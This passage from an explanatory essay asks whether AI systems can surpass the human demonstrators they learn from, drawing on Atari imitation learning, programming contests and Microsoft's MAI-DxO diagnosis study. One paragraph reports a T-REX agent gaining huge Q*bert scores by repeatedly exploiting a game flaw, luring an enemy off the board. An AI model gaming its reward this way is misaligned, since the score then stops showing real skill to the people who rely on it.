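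The agent without demonstrations learned from points alone. It beat the player's best attempt in 12 games, nearly as many as the agent with demonstrations, so most of the wins over the human needed no human data. The demonstrations mattered more in games where points are hard to find. In Hero, the agent with demonstrations averaged 105,929, against 99,320 for the player's best attempt and 22,290 for the agent without demonstrations. In Pitfall, a treasure hunt in which no earlier program had scored any points, the agent with demonstrations averaged 57, a record for a learning program, but the player had reached 47,821.

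### Learning a goal from ranked attempts

A video game supplies its own score, but many tasks do not. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, presented a method called T-REX that replaces the score with a ranking. It starts with a small set of attempts, 12 in the Atari experiments, ranked from worst to best. It then trains a neural network to give every screen a number, so that the numbers add up to a higher total for a better attempt. If attempts *i* and *j* have totals *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the network's probability that *j* is the better one is

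exp(*R*ⱼ) / (exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ)).

For example, if two attempts have totals of 2 and 3, the second has a 73 per cent probability of being better. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the ranking. In practice the network compares thousands of short clips from the attempts. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score on the screen so that the network could not use it. Finally, a new agent practises the game by reinforcement learning, with the network's numbers as its reward. It practised for 50 million frames, about ten days of continuous play at normal speed.

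An agent that imitates bad games of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, will play badly. But a network that has learned that better attempts leave fewer bricks can reward an agent for clearing more bricks than any demonstrator did. In Space Invaders, the screen the network rated highest showed every alien destroyed, which happened in none of the demonstrations.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. The table lists four of these games and includes the best attempt by Hester and colleagues' player.

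| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Hester and colleagues' player, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 79 |
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 19,844 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 99,450 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 |

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that played badly because Brown and colleagues had cut their training short, so beating them is not direct evidence of surpassing the best human play. Seven of the eight games also appear in Hester and colleagues' table, and T-REX beat the human player's best attempt in only one of them, Breakout. T-REX's scores also slightly overstate its typical performance, because they come from the best of three training runs.

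The agent's enormous gain in Q*bert came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board to score points, which no demonstrator had done. This earns far more points, but whether it makes the agent better at Q*bert depends on whether exploiting a flaw in the game counts.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX separately with recordings of human novices playing five games. It beat the novices' best score in three: Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). In Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which involve navigating mazes, it scored below even their average. The novices were a weak baseline, since the best Q*bert score by Hester and colleagues' player was more than a hundred times theirs.

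These rankings came from the true game scores. When Brown and colleagues instead paid people online to watch pairs of videos of the programs and pick the better attempt, the majority choice matched the scores 59 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game. The resulting agents still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. People who only judge play can therefore help train an agent that plays better than anything they were shown, even when their judgements are often wrong.

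### Why weak demonstrators are easier to beat

T-REX needs someone to rank the attempts. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which removes this step. D-REX trains an imitator, then replaces more and more of its actions with random ones. Noisier play is usually worse, so this produces a ranking without a human judge. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

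The D-REX paper distinguishes beating the average demonstration from beating the best one. Its Theorem 1 guarantees that the agent beats the average if perfect play outscores that average by more than the agent can lose through errors in the learned reward and differences between its behaviour and perfect behaviour. Suppose perfect play scores 100 and the agent can lose at most 30 points in these two ways. The agent then scores at least 70, so it is certain to beat any demonstrator who averages less than 70. It may or may not beat one who averages 80.

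The worse the demonstrator is, the easier it is to guarantee an improvement, so a headline such as "twice the demonstrator's score" means little without the demonstrator's level. The results in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, fit this pattern. The T-REX agent averaged −2 and beat partly trained programs that had averaged −15.6. D-REX's demonstrators were also partly trained programs, but they averaged 3.7, and its agent scored only −9.5. Pong was the only one of nine tasks in which D-REX failed to beat the best demonstration.

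An agent with a poor learned reward can fall short of its demonstrators even when there is plenty of room to surpass them. In one T-REX experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward as far as possible. With the weakest demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 1.6, the agent covered 4.9. With a better set, the best demonstration covered 54.6 and the agent only 7.3. A program trained on the true reward reached 182, so much better performance was possible, but the learned reward did not track real progress well enough for the agent to get there.

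### A games tester and the world records

Papers on Atari agents usually convert scores to a human scale. If random play scores *r*, a human scores *h* and the agent scores *a*, the agent's result is

100 × (*a* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*) per cent,

so that 0 means random play and 100 means human level. The usual value of *h* comes from a professional games tester with limited practice. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call this a "beginner" baseline and propose replacing it with the world record, which they found for 58 of the 61 games they used.

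The choice of human baseline changes the verdict. Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median score of about 200 per cent on the tester's scale. With the world records as the human score *h*, the median of the same published scores is 4.2 per cent, and only two are above 100. The median world record is about 4,400 per cent on the tester's scale. Rainbow learned without demonstrations, so these scores don't test for a ceiling on imitation, but they show that a "superhuman" score can mean little when the baseline is a beginner.

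In Yars' Revenge, a shooting game, Hester and colleagues' player scored 83,523 at best. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists scores of 102,557 for Rainbow and 15,000,105 for the world record. Rainbow beat a competent player's best attempt but covered less than 1 per cent of the distance from random play to the record. The T-REX agent scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, easily beating the novices it had learned from and falling within the range of Hester and colleagues' player (8,409 to 32,420). It too was far below the record in the same list, 89,218,328, which is over four thousand times its score.

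Some of this gap arises because people set the records over several hours, whereas researchers usually stopped an agent after 30 minutes. In Video Pinball, strong agents were still playing when time ran out, so a longer game would have given them more points. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and let it play without a time limit. Its median rose only from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent of the record scale, and the number of games in which it beat the record rose from one to three, so the record holders were still much better in most games.

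One cause was a mismatch between the score and the reward. Researchers had capped the reward for any single event at 1 to keep training stable. In Bowling this made a strike worth no more than knocking over one pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes.

These figures describe the agents of 2019, and later ones did much better. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* puts a later agent, Agent57, at 118 per cent on the record scale in Alien but only 28 per cent in Amidar. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which would take a person about 53 years of continuous play. Its score in Alien beats the best human score on record, but it had more practice than any human has had.

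### Counting the demonstrations an agent beats

Comparing an agent with the average or best demonstration requires a single score, but many tasks are judged on several measures, such as time, effort and jerkiness, and people disagree about which matters most. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, therefore define superhuman performance as a percentage. An agent is 78 per cent superhuman if it does at least as well as 78 per cent of human demonstrations on every measure at once. Such an agent is no worse overall than those demonstrations, however the measures are weighted, so nobody has to work out which measures mattered most to the demonstrator.

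Ziebart and colleagues' method penalises an agent for every cost on which it fails to beat a demonstration by a set margin. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat on every cost, so they soon stop affecting the training, whereas in a method that matches averages they make the agent perform worse. The researchers tested their method on a simple task, moving a cursor to a circle on a screen, which 20 people each did 300 times. On demonstrations that neither method had trained on, their agent was 78 per cent superhuman. An older method that tries to explain the average demonstration reached 50 per cent, and 72 per cent after the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data.

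This measure is strict enough that an agent can score zero on it and still beat every demonstrator on a weighted total. Suppose one person reaches the target in 0.6 seconds with a jerkiness of 10, and another takes 1.2 seconds with a jerkiness of 3. An agent that takes 0.8 seconds with a jerkiness of 5 is slower than the first person and jerkier than the second, so it is 0 per cent superhuman. But if each second adds ten penalty points and each unit of jerkiness adds one, the agent's total is 13, which is better than the two people's totals of 16 and 15.

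Ziebart and colleagues note in their conference slides that the set of fully superhuman behaviours shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty. One person who moves very fast and another who moves very smoothly may be enough to make a score of 100 per cent impossible. The 22 per cent of demonstrations that the cursor agent did not beat are therefore not all better than the agent. The result also depends on which costs the researchers choose, and because it counts demonstrations, it doesn't measure how many of the 20 people the agent would beat on average. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) extends the approach to demonstrators whose standards change as they gain skill or tire.

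### Robots and the controls that people use

People who teach robots often have to use clumsy equipment. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people control a simulated robot arm with a game controller that moved it along only one axis at a time. To bring the gripper to a cube, a person had to move it sideways, then forwards, then down, although the robot can move in all three directions at once. The researchers then tested the behaviour learned in simulation on a real arm, which had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly.

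Li and colleagues used the demonstrations to learn how close each situation is to the goal, rather than to copy individual movements as a plain imitator does. The last moment of a demonstration gets a value of 1, the moment before it 0.95, the one before that 0.95², and so on, and the robot receives a reward whenever the value rises. Earlier versions gave low values to situations that no demonstrator had been in, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues' method finds stretches of the robot's own path that start and end in situations whose values it can estimate confidently, then fills in the values between them. If the robot takes only six moves to go from 40 steps away from the goal to 10 steps away, it receives a reward for each of those moves.

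On the real arm, the robot took 12 seconds and the plain imitator took 100. The abstract of the conference version, *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (2026), gives 11 seconds for the robot. Both versions call this ten times faster, rounding up from about eight or nine.

Li and colleagues compare the robot with an imitator of the demonstrators and do not report how long the demonstrators would have taken on the real arm. The imitator probably moves much as they did, so the robot very likely beat their demonstrations. This shows that the robot is faster than people who have to use this controller, but it hardly shows that the robot is better at picking up cubes, since a person could pick up the cube by hand in a second or two.

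In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. The demonstrator was a program that could move in only four directions, and it took the shortest route possible with those moves, which was 32 steps. The learning agent could also move diagonally and took 25.2 steps on average, close to the minimum of 24. Its whole advantage over the demonstrator came from being able to move diagonally rather than from greater skill.

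Some of the arm's gain may also come from removing hesitation and wasted movement, which would be an improvement on the people and not just on their controller. Measuring that would require either letting the demonstrators move the arm along several axes at once or limiting the robot to one axis at a time, then timing the people and the robot on the same task. Li and colleagues report neither test for the arm.

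## AI systems in programming contests

Unlike the robot-arm experiment, programming contests give people and machines the same tasks and publish everyone's results. A contestant typically has a few hours to write programs for five to ten problems, each with a few example inputs and correct outputs. A server runs every submitted program on hidden tests to check that it is correct and fast enough.

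Contests also suit the ceiling claim because the contestants and the demonstrators are largely the same people. Codeforces, a contest website with more than 500,000 active users, publishes old submissions, and developers train models on them. A model's rank in a new Codeforces contest is therefore roughly its rank among its own demonstrators. The two groups match less closely for models trained on much of the web, but the strongest contestants have years of solutions online, so the best living expert is probably also the best demonstrator in the data.

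### AlphaCode and the middle of the field

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on human submissions to about 13,000 contest problems. All of this material was online before the test contests. By the paper's figures, about 36 per cent of the contest submissions were correct, so imitating them all without distinction would have taught the model many mistakes. The researchers labelled each submission as correct or incorrect and always prompted the trained model for a correct one.

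For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs, ran them on the example tests and discarded the roughly 99 per cent that failed. A second model then generated more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the surviving programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted up to ten programs, one from each group, starting with the largest. The largest group is the most likely to be correct because correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. The chess models benefited from a vote for much the same reason.

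Li, Choi and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3 per cent of participants did better than AlphaCode. In individual contests, that share ranged from 20.9 to 73.9 per cent.

AlphaCode's rank is close to that of the average demonstrator, since the middle of the field is at 50 per cent. A rank compares a model with the median contestant rather than the mean score, but the two are probably close enough here. AlphaCode clearly falls short of the best demonstrator, since more than a thousand people finished ahead of it even in its best contest.

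Whether AlphaCode beats the average demonstrator also depends on the submission limit. Li, Choi and colleagues chose a limit of ten, whereas Codeforces allows more submissions and penalises wrong ones. When they lifted the limit, AlphaCode's average rank improved to the top 48.8 per cent, just above the middle of the field, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4.

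Speed also matters, because Codeforces penalises late answers. The researchers simulated the timing, which has no fixed value because more chips would produce the same million programs sooner. AlphaCode would have lost to 48.4 per cent of participants with no time penalty and to 77.2 per cent with the largest possible penalty.

The baseline also depends on whether we count people or entries. Li, Choi and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than the ratings of 72 per cent of users who had competed in the previous six months, even though it placed slightly below the middle among contest entrants. They attribute the difference to stronger contestants entering more often, which makes the typical entrant in any one contest stronger than the typical user. The training data probably also overrepresents stronger contestants, since frequent contestants submit more solutions.

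AlphaCode owed most of its success to selecting from many generated programs. On average, fewer than one in a hundred of the largest model's programs passed even the example tests, while about 36 per cent of the human submissions were fully correct. This comparison is unfavourable to the model because people debug their programs before submitting them and skip problems they can't solve. Still, the model's individual programs seem to have been far worse than the average demonstrator's, and testing a huge number of them brought the system up to that level. On one set of problems, AlphaCode solved 21.0 per cent when it generated a thousand programs per problem and 34.2 per cent when it generated a million, with ten submissions in both cases.

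### One olympiad under two submission limits

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the leading programming contest for school pupils. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Contestants work alone on six problems over two days, each worth up to 100 points. Each problem consists of subtasks, some much easier than others, and a contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem. About half of the contestants win a medal, and the top twelfth win gold.

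OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how the system o1-ioi did at the 2024 olympiad. It had the same ten hours and submission limit as the pupils. For each problem, it generated 10,000 candidate programs and chose 50 to submit, using the example tests, tests it had written itself and a learned estimate of quality. OpenAI later tried other ways of submitting, and ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems.

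| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | By tests and estimated quality | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The attempts with the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

Under the same submission limit as the pupils, o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal. With 10,000 submissions, it passed the gold threshold of about 360 points.

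Only the score of 213 is a fair comparison with the pupils. A contestant limited to 50 submissions has to judge whether a program is right before submitting it, while one with unlimited submissions can use the olympiad's hidden tests to find out. The score of 362.14 shows that o1-ioi could write enough correct programs for gold, but it scored only 213 under the limit because it could not reliably tell which ones were correct. No pupil could have used the larger allowance. At the 2026 olympiad, which permitted one submission a minute, 10,000 submissions to a single problem would have taken almost seven days.

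The scoring makes the mismatch worse because a contestant's result is the sum of their best scores on each subtask across all attempts. With ten thousand submissions, the model's total combines its luckiest attempts, much like the composite baseline that takes the best human answer to each question. The gold threshold came from individuals with 50 submissions each. It would be fairer to compare the model's 362.14 with the pooled best answers of a large group of pupils.

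The newer model, o3, reached gold within the limit. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, but the problems were newer than the model's training data, and a search found no copies of them there. In its reasoning, before submitting a fast program, o3 often wrote a slow, simple one that was sure to be right and compared the two programs' outputs. It thus did on its own some of the checking that OpenAI's engineers had built around o1-ioi.

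### The 2025 finals

At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system won gold and finished behind only five of 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It was far better than the average contestant but still below the best. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) soon reached gold with a model that anyone can download, as they report in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They did so by generating many programs and grouping them by behaviour, much as AlphaCode had.

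At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system had the same problem sheet and the same five hours, and it solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 (AI News, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) calculated would have placed it second among the university teams.

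Whether Gemini surpassed the human contestants depends on the baseline. It solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* notes, but the best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved 12, more than the best team and more than all the teams combined, whose pooled solutions also covered only 11 problems. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission.

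The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan, come closer to a baseline of the best living programmers than contests for university students do, because they invite about a dozen of the strongest contestants in the world. In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they work on one open-ended task, such as finding the best schedule or route, where no one expects a perfect answer and the highest score wins.

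The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that an OpenAI model came second in the 2025 heuristic final after working alone for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

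### The best living contestants in 2026

A year later, the best human contestants lost both divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic task that they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this is hard to estimate.

In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two of the problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists, so even a composite of the best human answers would have covered only three. The Decoder reports that the system still had two problems unsolved after two hours and several attempts, and that it took about three hours to solve one of them. Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of the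 problems six months earlier.

OpenAI sponsored the event, and five problems are a small sample. But the system scored nearly double the runner-up, and the finalists are about the best available stand-in for the best living contestants. On this evidence, an AI system is now ahead of the best demonstrators, the best living experts and the best human on each question, at least within the length of a contest. According to Understanding AI, people will probably never again have a realistic chance against the best systems.

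The olympiad in August 2026 gave a similar result by a narrower margin. Nearly 400 pupils from more than 90 countries and regions took part, and Xu Qiwen of China came first with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran their system Ultra-CC on the problems during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, and the threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. They believe no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on any set of olympiad problems.

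Ultra-CC's run was unofficial and not supervised by the olympiad. Its lead over Xu was also within the system's normal variation. After the contest, the team ran a standard version of the system five more times, and it averaged 521.72, with a range from 495.0 to 545.8. The weakest of those runs would have lost to Xu by three points. However, Xu's score was the highest of nearly 400, and the top score in a large field usually includes some luck. Ultra-CC had only one live run, so it did not benefit from selecting the best of many scores.

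### Equal clocks and unequal machines

Ficek and colleagues matched some of the olympiad's conditions exactly and others not at all.

| Condition | Pupils at the 2026 olympiad | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two five-hour sessions | The same |
| Submissions | 50 per problem, at most one a minute | The same |
| Internet | None | None |
| Machines | One ordinary computer each | Up to 760 specialised AI chips |
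| Programs written | What one person can write | Up to 1,800 per problem |

They acknowledge that the resources in this comparison were unequal. Ultra-CC worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem and tested them on inputs it had made up before choosing its final ten.

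A submission limit restricts how often competitors can check their programs against the hidden tests, but not how many attempts they can make privately. A time limit restricts a person much more than a machine that can run hundreds of attempts at once. If Ultra-CC's programs took about as much text to produce as in the team's earlier tests, it generated about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. Ten hours of contest time could include as much computing as a single chip would do in 7,600 hours.

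Ficek and colleagues accepted worse individual attempts so that they could make more of them. They compressed the model's numbers, which let the chips produce text 3.7 times as fast but cut the model's score for a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent of the available points.

With one attempt at each 2025 problem, an earlier version averaged 304 points, well short of the gold threshold of 438.3. The five rounds raised its average to 502. The one-attempt score is not a fair comparison with humans either, since pupils can test a program, see its score and try again.

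Giving the human and the AI equal compute would be harder than giving them equal time. Xu would have gained little from 760 AI chips without an AI model to run on them, so the only practical way to equalise compute is to restrict the AI's. Spending is easier to compare. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says its agent beat 804 people to win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest with $1,300 of compute. That might pay an experienced programmer for a day or two, so at equal cost a person could have worked much longer than the contest lasted. Psyho's guess about the 2026 final suggests that extra days can matter, at least on heuristic tasks.

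### Reinforcement learning and program-written solutions

The recent ranks are not evidence of what imitation alone can achieve, because the systems that earned them also used reinforcement learning. Even AlphaCode used a mild form of it, which trained the model only on the recorded human programs and concentrated on solutions that were already likely under the model. In one comparison with 100,000 programs per problem, this raised the share of problems solved from 20.2 to 21.5 per cent, so AlphaCode remains fairly close to imitation plus selection.

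In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-4o, which lacked the later models' training in long reasoning, earned a simulated Codeforces rating of 808, at the 11th percentile. Its successor o1 reached 1673, at the 89th, and o3 reached 2724, at the 99.8th. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for most of this improvement. The models also differed in other ways, so GPT-4o's result is at best a rough guide to what imitation can achieve without reinforcement learning.

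Unusually, Ultra-CC's latest demonstrators were AI models. Ficek and colleagues started with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate GLM-5.2's solutions. On a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0 per cent, and the model trained on its solutions scored 59.4 per cent before the compression. The team also trained a much smaller model on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which shows the effect of imitation more clearly.

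| Test, one attempt | Small model before imitation | After imitation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 olympiad | 21.7% | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| 2025 ICPC finals | 16.9% | 47.3% | 65.8% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems | 17.6% | 70.7% | 69.5% |

The small model improved enormously through imitation but remained clearly below its teacher on two tests and about level on the third. Reinforcement learning then added one to four percentage points. With only one strong teacher, there are no disagreements between people for a vote to settle, and the single-attempt results look much as the simple ceiling claim predicts. Ultra-CC also scored below its teacher on a single attempt. Whenever it outscored the best pupil in the world, it was allowed at least 1,000 programs per problem and could choose among them.

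## Medical diagnosis with and without reference materials

To compare an AI system with doctors, researchers have to recruit the doctors and decide what they may consult. Microsoft changed what doctors could consult between two published versions of a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. In the 2025 version, doctors without reference materials correctly diagnosed about 20 per cent of a set of hard cases. In the 2026 version, doctors who could use textbooks and search the web reached 36 per cent. MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent or more in both versions.

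### Turning published cases into a test

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases for teaching, with the patient's history, test results and final diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI is first given a two- or three-sentence summary, for example that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antibiotics have not helped. They can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a final diagnosis.

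A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. If they order a test that does not appear in the published case, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. It originally answered "Not Available", but then they could tell that they had departed from the diagnostic steps in the published case.

Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or five counts as correct, which roughly means the patient would have received the right treatment. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, as did the main version of MAI-DxO, so the Judge might have favoured the AI's answers. But when Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from the AI and half from doctors, they disagreed with the Judge on only five, and in four of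 those they thought it had scored too strictly.

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors: one ranks the likeliest diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

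With o3, the panel saved a lot of money but added little accuracy. o3 alone diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. The panel reached 81.9 per cent for $4,735, or 79.9 per cent for about $2,400 when it had to keep to a budget. Running several panels and combining their conclusions gave the highest score, 85.5 per cent. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

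### The 21 generalists of 2025

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper as the AI and on average diagnosed 19.9 per cent of their cases correctly, at a cost of $2,963 per case. The best physician diagnosed 41 per cent correctly.

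The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's main scores cover all 304. The AI did slightly better on those 56, where the panel without a budget scored 83.9 per cent, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. The journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the answers to those cases.

The doctors had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, far less than a hospital would spend on such a patient. Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study and did not tell them whether their answers were right, which may have encouraged them to move on quickly.

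MAI-DxO clearly beat the average and the best of the 21 doctors, but it may not have beaten a baseline that takes the best human answer to each case. The doctors made 764 diagnoses, or nearly 14 per case. If each diagnosis had an independent 20 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right in about 95 per cent of cases. The true figure is surely lower, since some cases must have been too hard for nearly all the doctors, but it could still be close to the AI's score.

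Even GPT-4o, which is closer to a pure imitator than o3, scored 49.3 per cent, higher than the best doctor. But the doctors were not its demonstrators. Much of what a language model learns about rare diseases comes from textbooks and journal articles, written largely by specialists. In Abreu and colleagues' example of a lawyer and a doctor, a model can beat every one of its demonstrators overall by answering each question like the person who knows that subject. A model that does the same in medicine will easily beat a family doctor on a wide range of rare diseases without knowing more about any one disease than the people who wrote about it.

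### What textbooks and web searches added

The 2025 study barred doctors from using search engines, language models and any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues explained that the original cases are online, so a doctor might have found the published answer, and that some search engines show AI-written summaries, so a doctor who searched might in effect have been using AI. They acknowledged that doctors at work are free to look things up.

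Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied the new version of the study, published in *Science* in October. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports human scores on the hard cases both with and without references, so readers can estimate how much the references helped. The new study also included more typical cases from American emergency departments.

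| Version and cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| 2026, hard cases, no references | 22% | 83% |
| 2026, hard cases, textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

Between the two versions, the human score on the hard cases rose by about 16 percentage points, from 19.9 to 36 per cent. Doctors without references scored about two points higher than in 2025, so the other 14 points probably came from the references, assuming the doctors with and without them were otherwise similar. If some doctors found the published case online, 36 per cent overstates their skill, but most searches evidently did not lead to the answer.

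The AI's score stayed within its 2025 range, although Microsoft had moved to newer models. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the new study again attributes much of the system's ability to the underlying models.

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft put its AI's accuracy at more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians". *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described the new version as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Almost all of the difference between "four times" and "twice" comes from letting the doctors look things up, rather than from changes to the AI. The AI's lead in percentage points shrank much less, from 61 without references to 47 with them.

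### Why an equal ban is not equal

A ban on references is less fair than it looks, even if the AI cannot search the web either, because a language model has been trained on much of the literature and retains what it learned. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance models lose without web search in theoretical physics. It gave 50 unpublished research calculations, collected from specialists, to five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to write and run programs. Each agent attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

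| Agent's model | Solved without web search | Solved with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25 | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 21 |

Web search raised scores by about half a problem in 50 on average, which is well within the noise of a single run. It also caused some mistakes, including one problem that Opus got wrong because it used starting data from a paper it had found instead of the data in the question. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They give an example of a problem that no human could attempt without looking up the paper behind it, because the notation would make no sense.

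The 14 points that doctors gained cannot be compared directly with the one point that the physics agents gained, because medical cases and physics calculations are different tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that banning references handicaps people much more than it handicaps a language model. The 36 per cent figure is therefore the fairer of Microsoft's two baselines.

Allowing references creates the opposite problem, since the answers to published cases can be found by searching. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by asking for problems whose solutions nobody could look up. A medical test could do the same with cases the journal had not yet published, so both the doctors and the AI could search freely.

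### Generalists, specialists and hospital teams

Hard cases like these normally go to specialists or to teams from several departments. IT之家 points out that the 2026 study did not include those specialists, and 박 notes that the news site TechCrunch raised the same objection. Letting family doctors consult a textbook does not address this objection.

Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because no single specialist would suit such a wide range of cases, and they called the doctors' score a "first-order approximation". They argued that generalists and specialists work together because nobody can master all of medicine. An AI that combines the breadth of one with the depth of the other, they argued, will naturally outperform any single doctor. They left open whether researchers should compare such a system with individual physicians or with a whole hospital team.

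This reply explains the result well, but it also narrows the result to MAI-DxO being better than a generalist working alone at diagnosing rare and difficult diseases. The study does not show that the system is better than an oncologist at diagnosing cancer, or better than the hospital.

The physics test compares an AI with specialists more directly. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. They estimate that a world expert in the right field could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would take much longer. Astra had to beat a specialist in the relevant field on each problem, rather than a single physicist on all 50.

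A medical version would be harder to design. Handing each case to the right specialist would reveal part of the answer, because an oncologist who receives a case will suspect cancer. A fairer test would start the AI and a generalist from the same few sentences, and let the generalist refer the patient, consult colleagues and use all the hospital's normal tools. Neither version of Microsoft's study tested specialists or teams of this kind, so we don't know whether they would beat the AI's 83 per cent on the hard cases.

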